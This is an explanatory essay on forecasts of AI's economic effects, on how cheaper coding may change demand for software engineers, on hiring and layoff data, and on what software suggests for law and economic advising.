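In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026), who studies the economics of AI at the research organisation RAND, traces the range of forecasts, from 0.1 to 30 percent of added annual growth, to three assumptions and suggests data that could test each. On an annual basis, the gap between the Acemoglu and Korinek estimates he compares is more than 200-fold, rather than the 25-fold he reports. He compares 0.71 percent over ten years, from an earlier version of Acemoglu's estimate, with 18 percent growth every year.

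According to Shenk, Acemoglu expects AI to stay largely confined to easy tasks, while Korinek thinks task difficulty is continuous and AI will handle harder tasks as developers use more computing power. Shenk proposes using wages to test the two views. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople stay valuable, that favours Acemoglu's view, whereas pay gaps between occupations that shrink as AI spreads, faster than retraining could explain, would favour Korinek's.

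Wages will be slow to show which view is right. If AI moves from easy tasks to hard ones, copywriters' pay should fall before teachers' pay on Korinek's view too. Nurses' pay is also a poor test of whether AI can reason, because much of their work is physical. Lawyers' and accountants' pay would be a better test, since their work includes hard judgements but isn't physical.

Forecasts also differ on whether institutions will let firms use what AI can do. Shenk contrasts the OECD, which expects regulation, liability and licensing to slow adoption, with Goldman Sachs, which expects investors to pay for whatever is profitable. AI might speed up its own adoption by automating the paperwork for regulators. Shenk suggests checking whether adoption accelerates in regulated industries such as health care. A forecaster could regard AI as fully general and still expect institutions to slow its adoption,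 as the OECD does.

The remaining assumption is about whether AI can automate innovation. If it can, the number of researchers no longer limits discovery. Shenk would look at patents per dollar of research spending, the success rate of clinical trials and, above all, whether research output begins to grow with computing power rather than with the number of scientists.

In May 2026, Shenk judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, though not decisively. Pay gaps between occupations were not shrinking, and patents per researcher had not visibly accelerated. But he also noted that forecasts of explosive growth concern later years, and that scientific results take a long time to appear in such data.

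### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, give another reason why better AI might leave growth almost unchanged. They argue in *Organizing Intelligence* that firms produce things in groups, while most tests measure one AI agent at a time. Their model therefore separates competence, which is skill at individual tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others.

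In their main example, every worker has one score for coding and another for writing. A firm's competence is

2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

where each score is the average across its workers, so the weaker skill counts most. A coder with 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 on both and have a competence of 5. Teams of specialists can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person.

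The same formula shows how limited a coding tool would be. An AI that scores 18 for coding and 1 for writing would have a competence of only 1.9 by itself. If it worked with the human writer, the pair would reach 6.6. That is only a third more than the two people achieve together, even though the AI codes twice as well as the human coder.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, output per worker is highest when the firm has

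1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

workers, where y is their average coordination score. With a score of 0.75, the best size is 6 workers, and with 0.99 it is 174. Once the score passes 1, output per worker keeps rising with size, and one giant AI firm can take over a market that is large enough. Higher competence makes a firm more productive but leaves its best size unchanged.

If AI only matches the average person in both respects, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs. But the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, because firms can copy the AI and the extra output lowers prices. In a note on the paper, Imas says AI's effects will probably appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

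Job losses can then come gradually or suddenly. In one variant, AI gets better at the tasks, and a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists bit by bit. In another, AI gets better at coordination. When its coordination score reaches about 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. That score is well below 1, so a sudden change would not require giant AI firms.

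Imas and colleagues think current AI coordinates poorly. They cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. If they are right, a forecaster who looks only at how many tasks AI can do will expect large effects too soon.

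The model does not predict how soon or how fast the economy would grow. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they call the formula for output in the example "a little 'ad hoc'". No existing test produces a score comparable to the 0.85, so nobody can yet tell how close real AI agents are to it.

### Forecasts in the second half of 2026

Some forecasters raised their growth forecasts in 2026, but not necessarily because they thought AI could do more. *AI助力全球经济跑赢趋势，风险向明年聚集* (2026), a November article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that in revisions tracked by Bloomberg Economics, the economies whose 2026 forecasts had risen most were mainly those benefiting from AI-related demand. South Korea, which makes computer chips, had the largest increase, and the forecast for the United States also rose.

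Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it for office work. If an American company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on chips made in South Korea, the project adds about $4 billion to American GDP and $6 billion to South Korea's. Forecasters can therefore expect AI spending to raise growth even if they believe that AI is a coding tool or that it will disappoint.

Bank of America's economists likewise focus on investment. They see the path of AI spending as the main uncertainty for the American economy in 2027, according to 财联社's *美银2027年展望* (2026). If AI spending keeps growing fast, the Federal Reserve might have to raise interest rates to 5 percent or more.

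AI's capability plays a larger role in the OECD's estimates from earlier in the year. According to Conversable Economist (2026), these estimates vary with the speed of adoption, and the most optimistic one also assumes that AI's capabilities expand. Most private-sector economists remain cautious, with mainstream estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, according to BMO, a Canadian bank.

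The recent rise in productivity growth may not justify a higher forecast. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board find that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and they think the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June. Furman sees early signs of a small gain from AI, according to EconoTimes, but considers the evidence debatable.

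A few forecasters expect much more. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon predicts average growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Economists in the survey expected growth close to that only if AI progressed rapidly. The same article describes a bet on whether American output per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against.

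## What happens to the demand for software engineers

A faster-growing economy could employ more software engineers or fewer. AI lets each engineer produce more, so the same amount of software takes fewer people. It also makes software cheaper, so customers buy more of it. The number of jobs depends on which effect is larger.

Economists describe how customers respond with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose AI doubles what each engineer can produce and competition forces companies to pass on the whole saving, so that the price of software halves. If the elasticity is a constant e, customers buy 2^e times as much software. Since each engineer now produces twice as much, employment becomes

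2^e / 2 = 2^(e − 1)

times its old level.

| Price elasticity | Software sold (multiple of old level) | Engineers employed (multiple of old level) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

In this example, engineers' work accounts for the entire price, so jobs grow whenever the elasticity exceeds 1. If it accounts for only 60 percent, and the rest pays for sales staff, servers and profit, doubling engineers' productivity cuts the price by 30 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy 71 percent more software, but employment would still fall by 15 percent. To keep employment from falling, the elasticity would have to be about 1.9 or higher.

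A doubling of productivity is also larger than the gains found in most studies of finished software. If coding takes up 30 percent of an engineer's week and becomes five times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.32 times as fast. Employment would then fall by 13 percent if the price elasticity of demand for software were 0.5, or rise by 15 percent if it were 1.5.

### How much more software customers would buy

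People who argue about the elasticity rarely offer a number for it. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write *AI as Normal Technology*, call demand for software highly price elastic. They point out that the number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions, while the amount of software grew a millionfold. In farming, by contrast, machines eliminated most of the jobs because people can only eat so much. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) think it is unclear in advance whether demand for coding is elastic, though they expect it to respond more in the long run, when businesses have had time to develop new products.

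The history of programming can't settle this, because the price of software changed while computers were also becoming cheap and spreading to offices and pockets. Customers would have wanted far more software even if its price had stayed the same.

The elasticity can also fall over time. The Boston University research group TPRI (2026) describes how machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth in the 19th century. Cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer attracted many new sales, and better machines reduced employment.

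Some kinds of software may already be close to that point. Consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, which may be why total ratings didn't rise when many more iPhone apps were released. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more room for growth in software for companies, which still do many things by hand. They add that most software engineers already work outside the software industry.

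GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, forecasts that there will be more software and more people building it than ever. Willison (2026), a developer, hopes this is right but advises treating the forecast with a lot of skepticism, because GitLab's share price had halved in a year and its business depends on how many people build software.

### When more software needs fewer engineers

Even if demand for software is highly elastic, engineers benefit only if they are still needed to produce the extra software. Suppose a program takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, including 12 hours of writing code, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. The table compares an AI system that only writes the code with one that also does most of the specifying, reviewing and testing. The AI costs are hypothetical.

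| | Engineer's hours per program | Cost of AI per program | Price | Programs sold (multiple) | Total engineering hours (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | $0 | $4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| AI writes the code | 28 | $200 | $3,000 | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| AI also does most of the other work | 4 | $600 | $1,000 | 8 | 0.8 |

If AI is a coding tool, each additional program still needs 28 hours of work that only an engineer can do, and engineers' total hours rise by 8 percent. If AI is a general reasoning technology, customers could buy eight times as much software while engineers work a fifth fewer hours. Engineers' total hours fall in the second case because AI accounts for most of the price. Their hours per program fall by 90 percent but the price falls by only 75 percent, so sales don't grow enough to offset the lost hours. If AI did the remaining four hours too, selling more software would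 create no work for engineers.

People who aren't engineers might do whatever human work remains. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj expects more software engineering than ever, but thinks most of the people doing it won't consider themselves engineers. A lawyer, for example, could build her own program for tracking court deadlines. Specialists who understand what they are building would remain in fields such as high-performance computing, but they would be fewer than today's software engineers.

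Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that non-specialists will take over software work. People had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but specialists kept doing the work each time. In their view, the hard part was always making good decisions and taking responsibility for them, not the syntax. They concede that the distinction may be semantic, since people will certainly spend more time getting computers to do new things. But it matters a great deal to today's engineers, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether those engineers will fill the new roles.

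### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor described software development as a sandwich with three layers. The first, deciding, means framing the problem, specifying what the program should do and planning the work. The second, executing, means designing and writing the program. The third, delivering, covers testing, checking, fitting the program into existing systems and maintaining it. They think AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

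If a hospital wants a program to rebook cancelled appointments, someone has to decide whether an urgent patient can displace one who has waited for months, and which staff may overrule the program. An AI agent can then write the code in an afternoon. Afterwards, someone has to test it on the hospital's real calendar and take responsibility if it books one surgeon into two theatres at once. The work before and after the coding requires a good understanding of both the hospital and the code, which takes time to develop.

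Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies, whose estimates of the share of time developers spend coding ranged from 9 to 61 percent. They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Only 44 percent of the code the agents produced ended up in the developers' saved changes. Developers asked the agent to explain existing code in 19 percent of requests and to write new code in 13 percent. These developers volunteered to have their sessions recorded, so they may not be typical.

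Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improvements in capability alone will not enable models to take over the other two layers, and they give a different reason for each.

Deciding stays with people because companies compete. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every company can use it to make that decision equally well, so doing so no longer gives any of them an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complex. Delivering stays with people because someone has to be accountable. Today's AI is too unreliable for a company to release important software that nobody has checked. Even if AI became reliable enough, society could use law and professional norms to keep humans responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises and controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

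Narayanan has since gone further, presenting a slide in his keynote at a major machine-learning conference in which deciding and delivering have grown as execution has shrunk (Fortune, 2026). This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that code reviews became longer after companies adopted agents.

### Whether agents will take over the rest

Others expect agents to do much more of the job. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on such changes, thinks companies will most likely end up with a "self-driving engineering core", in which agents build and run most software and humans do only what requires judgement. Osmani divides the work similarly in *Own the Outer Loop*. Agents investigate, implement plans, test the results and report back, while engineers decide, verify, approve and take responsibility for the outcome.

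Osmani agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that humans stay responsible, but he assigns testing to agents, while Narayanan and Kapoor count it as part of delivery. Agents have also taken on other parts of delivery. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, AI came to review more changes than people did. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete without help most of the tasks in monitoring training runs, a kind of operations work.

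Unreliability is also a limit on capability, so better models could weaken that part of the argument for human delivery. The rest of the argument appeals to law and norms, which depend on what governments and companies choose. Some organisations, such as Debian, already insist on human review, but others have strong financial reasons to do without it.

Being accountable for a program also takes less time than reading all of it. An engineer might sign off on the work of ten agents after examining a summary and a few risky changes. Similarly, a crane operator is responsible for every lift but does the work of many labourers, so a building site with cranes needs fewer people to move materials unless much more gets built.

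The competition argument has the same gap. It explains why somebody will have to make difficult decisions, but not how many people that will take. A company might need one excellent architect where it once employed twelve engineers who each made smaller decisions. The experiment with AI research agents, which Kapoor helped to lead, shows that agents can be strong engineers with poor judgement, but a later model could overcome that weakness.

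Rising expectations could preserve more jobs than either argument suggests. A developer who commented on the essay runs a product search engine that works as it always has, but colleagues now complain that it has "degraded" because they are used to search engines that understand context. Meeting their new expectations takes far more work than building the original did. If customers respond to cheaper coding by demanding better programs, the hours per program will fall more slowly than in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a good case that software will still need some human work, but a weaker case that it will employ as many engineers as it does now.

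### Job postings and hires

Data on job vacancies go back far enough to show what happened before AI could have had much effect. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) uses daily figures from the hiring site Indeed, indexed so that the number of postings on 1 February 2020 equals 100. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, published its own analysis in July 2026. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses TrueUp's count of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and Live Data Technologies' records of people changing jobs.

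| Data | What they count | Period | Change (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | US software postings | 28 February to 30 November 2022 | −39 |
| Indeed | US software postings | late February 2025 to mid-2026 | almost +15 |
| Indeed | US software postings | May 2025 to 9 October 2026 | +28 |
| TrueUp | engineering openings at technology companies | year to November 2026 | +2.5 |
| Live Data Technologies | US hires of software engineers | 2022 peak to the year ending April 2026 | −53 |
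| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | jobs in computer systems design and related services | March 2023 to September 2026 | −5 |

The first row ends on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pallás points out that more than half of the eventual fall in software postings had happened by then. Postings had peaked at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that no other field had such a large boom and bust. Much of the fall was therefore a correction after the boom. An Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive in late 2025 also attributed weak technology hiring partly to overstaffing after the pandemic, with AI as a more recent factor.

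Two weeks after the peak, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which went from 0.08 to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. Software is sensitive to interest rates because companies pay engineers now for products that earn money later. A project that costs $1 million today and brings in $1.2 million after five years returns about 3.7 percent a year, which makes sense if the company can borrow at 1 percent but not at 6. A tax change in 2022 made matters worse by requiring companies to deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of immediately.

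The recovery since early 2025 is harder to interpret. Indeed's Hiring Lab dates it to the launch of Claude Code, calling the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", and notes that total job postings fell 7 percent while software postings rose. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but those occupations generally recovered most in the final year. One would expect this pattern if agents had made engineers more valuable.

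But interest rates have come down from their peak, and Congress restored the immediate tax deduction in July 2025. If higher rates and the loss of the deduction caused part of the fall in software postings, then lower rates and the restored deduction should account for part of the recovery. Postings were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level when Indeed Hiring Lab published its analysis.

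The figures from technology companies are weaker. Engineering openings in TrueUp's data grew 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, then almost stopped growing, and there were fewer in November 2026 than in March. Indeed covers all kinds of employers, so demand may have shifted towards banks, hospitals and other firms that build software for their own use, though neither source measures this directly.

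Engineering openings have risen 44 percent since January 2024 in Rachitsky's data, while hires have fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that companies find it harder to recruit great engineers. Another possibility is that they advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. Pallás cites an estimate by Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, that 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform were "ghost jobs" of this kind.

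Demand has held up best for the people who decide what to build. Openings for product managers, who choose what a product should do and for whom, have grown 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Product managers' share of hires in five core product roles rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent, although companies have not hired more of them in total. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding what to build becomes more important as coding gets cheaper. They also suggest that some of this work may go to people who are not engineers.

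### Slower growth in programming jobs

Software employment has fallen much less than job postings. Postings fell around 70 percent from their peak, but computer systems design, the industry that includes most contract software work, has lost only about 5 percent of its jobs. Companies mainly stopped hiring and kept the people they had.

In a March 2026 paper, Crane and Soto track employment by occupation instead of by industry. They use a monthly household survey to count "coders", people in occupations that rely heavily on programming, who make up about 3.7 percent of American workers. The number of coders grew 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterwards.

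Part of this slowdown could have occurred because the industries that employ coders were struggling. To exclude this effect, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if they had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 people, including 100 coders, and grows by 10 percent. If coders kept their share, the bank would have 110. If it has only 104, something that affected coders in particular must explain the missing six. Nationally, this gap has grown by about 3 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, or roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

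Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders probably found other work, some of it in management or other roles that still use their skills. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which would fit a gradual response to better models. But a statistical test for when the trend changed puts the change in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that this date reflects the end of the pandemic. When they make the group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, most of the estimates stay negative, but about half lose statistical significance.

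The method removes the effect of interest rates only if struggling companies cut jobs equally across occupations. A company that postpones a new product because borrowing has become expensive might keep its accountants and salespeople but hire fewer programmers. That would look like a shock to coders even if AI had nothing to do with it. The 2022 tax change raises the same problem, although the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

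The estimate also leaves out jobs that cheaper software might create. When Crane and Soto apply their method to bank tellers, it correctly detects that cash machines reduced the need for tellers in each bank. Yet the number of tellers held roughly steady from about 1980, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Similarly, coders could become a smaller share of every company's staff while their total number grows. That number has grown so far, though slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the missing coders may have started businesses with AI's help.

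Firms may also have slowed hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects to need fewer programmers in two years has good reason to delay hiring. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that AI has already made programmers more productive. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in engineering jobs at firms that had adopted agents, though they could not rule out a sizeable one.

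### Young and experienced workers

Demand has been stronger for senior engineers than for junior ones. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Pallás quotes, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown.

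The most detailed evidence on age comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. Payroll records show whom firms employ, whereas job postings may become less reliable as AI makes it easier to advertise jobs that nobody intends to fill.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample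 grew by about 6 percent.

The 19 percent figure covers many exposed occupations, such as customer service, while the AI Index's similar figure covers only developers. The gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain it.

Interest rates don't explain much of it either. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to them narrows the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. However, the adjustment relies on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office work in 2022.

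Pandemic over-hiring can account for part of the decline. The most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020. But they had lost this advantage by November 2022, and then fell roughly 17 points behind.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrinks from 18 to 9 points. In another version of their sample, it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. One explanation is that the pandemic disrupted young graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

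The pattern may also be weaker in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for software. The summary presents all the results as descriptive, not as proof that AI caused the change.

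Hiring explains the gap better than dismissals do. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI. But hiring of young workers fell further in those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the clearest employment declines where people use AI to automate tasks, and flat or rising employment where people mainly use it to assist their own work. A general hiring freeze would also hurt young people most, because they don't yet have a job to keep, but it would not predict this pattern.

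They suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and complements knowledge that comes from experience. In software, a new graduate might know a programming language well but not why the company's billing system handles refunds strangely. This matches Narayanan and Kapoor's layers, since junior engineers do more of the executing and senior engineers do more of the deciding and delivering.

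Pay complicates this explanation, because base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed. If employers had simply lost interest in young developers, their pay would probably have lagged. It may instead have grown faster because companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average, or because fewer young people entered the field.

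Hiring fewer junior engineers could lead to a shortage of senior ones. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that people learn to decide and deliver by executing, and predicts too few experienced engineers within five years. Each company saves money by leaving the training to others, but if they all do this, they would compete for the same few senior engineers. The shortage may not happen if agents can do senior engineers' work by then.

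### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies have attributed several large layoffs to AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these explanations are false. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In April, Snap cut about 1,000 jobs, and its chief executive mainly cited AI, which he said was generating 65 percent of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and about 150 of the cuts were to various roles in the augmented reality division, not to programmers across the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

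Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes. They did so because it sounded better than financial trouble.

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask companies whether technological innovation or automation had contributed to a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none said it had. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 workers. The filings covered about 25,000 workers in total, so this was roughly 0.2 percent. The answers are not conclusive, because the cause of a layoff is often ambiguous and companies may prefer not to blame automation in an official document. Even companies that credit AI when talking to investors have less reason to do so in a labour department filing.

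Companies may also lay people off because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives published by Harvard Business Review, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had done so because of AI they had already introduced. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories. Even if that is right, some people have lost their jobs because of AI, though companies that overestimated it may have to hire again.

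Layoff notices would not capture most of AI's effect if companies adjust by hiring less. Dismissing engineers means paying severance and losing what they know about the company's systems, while waiting for people to leave avoids severance and doesn't hurt morale. A company with 100 engineers that loses 10 percent of them each year and replaces none would have 81 left after two years without ever having to file a notice.

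## What software engineering can and cannot predict about other professions

Some people use the short history of coding agents to forecast what will happen to lawyers, accountants and economists. They argue that engineers mostly reason at a computer, as these professionals do, and that AI reached engineers first for temporary reasons, such as their enthusiasm for new tools. They therefore expect the same changes in other professions as AI improves. Shumer made this argument about everyone who works at a screen. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest that their employer could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy.

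Even if the argument is right, it implies less change than people often assume, because software engineering hasn't disappeared. Finished work grew much less than code did, and demand weakened most for young engineers. If accounting follows software engineering, the effects should be similar at first.

The comparison also applies only to people who do most of their work at a computer. *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (Emerson, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a report for the consultancy BCG, estimates that 43 percent of American jobs are in roles where AI could automate at least 40 percent of the work. The other 57 percent depend heavily on physical presence, manual work or sustained contact with people.

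### Which differences only cause delay

Programmers adopt new tools early, but this advantage is probably temporary. Financial advisors and public relations specialists already use AI about as widely as software developers do, though many may use it only for drafts.

Much of programming's advantage in training data may also be temporary. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, but AI labs can pay for examples in other fields, and 363 office tasks were enough to change how one agent worked. Labs can't easily buy knowledge that people have never written down, such as which of a law firm's clients will tolerate a risky clause, so an agent would have to learn it inside each firm.

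Licensing rules can delay AI's effect or change it permanently. If a hospital needs approval before it can use AI with patient records, the delay ends when it gets approval. But if the law requires a licensed professional to examine and sign every document, each document will need some human time no matter how good the AI becomes.

The lack of automatic tests also affects how much time AI can eventually save. Suppose a task takes a professional h hours by hand. With AI, she spends v hours checking a draft, which is good enough to use with probability q. If it isn't, she does the task herself. On average she needs

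v + (1 − q) × h

hours. Take a task with h = 10 and q = 0.8. A programmer with good tests might check the draft in one hour, and so need 3 hours on average, a saving of 70 percent. A lawyer who has to read everything closely might take six hours to check it and need 8 hours on average, a saving of 20 percent. With a perfect model the savings would rise to 90 and 40 percent. The lawyer can't save more than that unless she finds a faster way to check or decides to check less.

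Anthropic's staff already have this problem outside programming. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which suggests that they don't read all the output.

### Law, task by task

Some legal tasks are much easier to check than others. The last column in the table is a judgement, because nobody has measured how demand for each task responds to its price.

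| Task | What someone can check quickly | Who answers for a mistake | Would clients buy more if it cost less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding past cases | whether a case exists and contains the quoted words | the lawyer who signs the filing | a little |
| Reviewing contracts before a merger | a sample, by comparing it with a lawyer's own reading | the firm | probably, since buyers could have more of them read |
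| Drafting a routine contract | names, dates and cross-references | the firm, perhaps years later | probably, since many small businesses do without a lawyer |
| Advising a client whether to settle | very little, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out | the lawyer, though the client decides | a little |
| Arguing in court | who won, but not whether the argument was the reason | the lawyer | a little, since courts can hear only so many cases |

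In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A search of a legal database would have caught them, but it would be much less help in spotting a real case that doesn't support the argument, so a lawyer still has to read the cited cases.

Mistakes in law can also be harder to correct than mistakes in software. A software company can often fix a faulty program the following week, but a badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble until the parties fall out five years later, when one of them stands to gain by refusing a correction. So lawyers have good reason to keep checking AI's drafts even when they contain no more errors than a junior colleague's.

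Licensing affects who benefits from cheaper legal work. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, so selling AI to law firms is easier than selling the public a product that replaces them. If a firm drafts a contract in two hours instead of ten but charges the same fee, its clients have no reason to buy more contracts, and the firm needs fewer lawyers to draft the same number. Elastic demand therefore protects jobs only if competition lowers the fee.

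Emerson and colleagues at BCG see unmet demand for legal work in compliance, regulatory review and contract management, and they put many lawyers in the same category as software engineers. Lawsuits may be different because if research becomes cheap for both sides, each can file more motions that the other has to answer. Lawyers could then work as many hours as before even though clients get little more for their money.

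The hiring data are limited. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60 percent since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. This looks like the pattern among software engineers, but vacancies can change much more than employment, as they did in software.

Law firms are also hiring other kinds of staff. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that the American firm Cooley is recruiting for 14 technology positions. A survey by Relativity found that AI had increased legal recruitment worldwide (So, *AI has boosted recruitment in legal professions worldwide*, 2026). Relativity sells software to lawyers, so it benefits if they believe this.

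### Furman's ten economists

In October 2026, Furman told Axios that if he were running the Council of Economic Advisers and had to choose between 20 staff and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. After many economists objected, he said more precisely in November that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did when he ran it. Those 35 included about ten senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and about ten junior staff. The ten people working with AI would attend meetings, deal with the press and Congress, and talk constantly with other economists to test their ideas and find new ones.

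Furman's confidence comes partly from Paperwright, a system he built that turns a short prompt into an economics paper. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) describes giving it one sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum wage increase. It produced 90 pages in three hours, while he taught a class and ate lunch. The system finds the data, runs the analysis and sends the paper to its own AI referees. His interviewer, Scott Wallsten, asked how anyone would know which studies to believe if every side in a debate could produce competent-looking ones overnight.

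The council's tasks also differ in how easy they are to check.

| Task | What someone can check quickly | Who answers for a mistake | Would the White House want more if it cost less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the monthly jobs report | the figures | the chair | a little, since there is one report a month |
| Estimating a policy's effect | the data and whether the code runs, but not whether the policy caused the difference | the chair | probably, for proposals that now get no estimate |
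| Forecasting growth | nothing until the official figures appear | the administration | a little |
| Talking the President out of a bad plan | very little, because nobody sees what the plan would have done | the chair | it depends how many bad plans there are |

Furman's critics mostly have tasks like the last one in mind. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden. Bernstein says the President's staff want to know how a jobs report fits their agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, and that the ability to read the room is "paramount". Furman could agree and reply that ten people are enough for this work.

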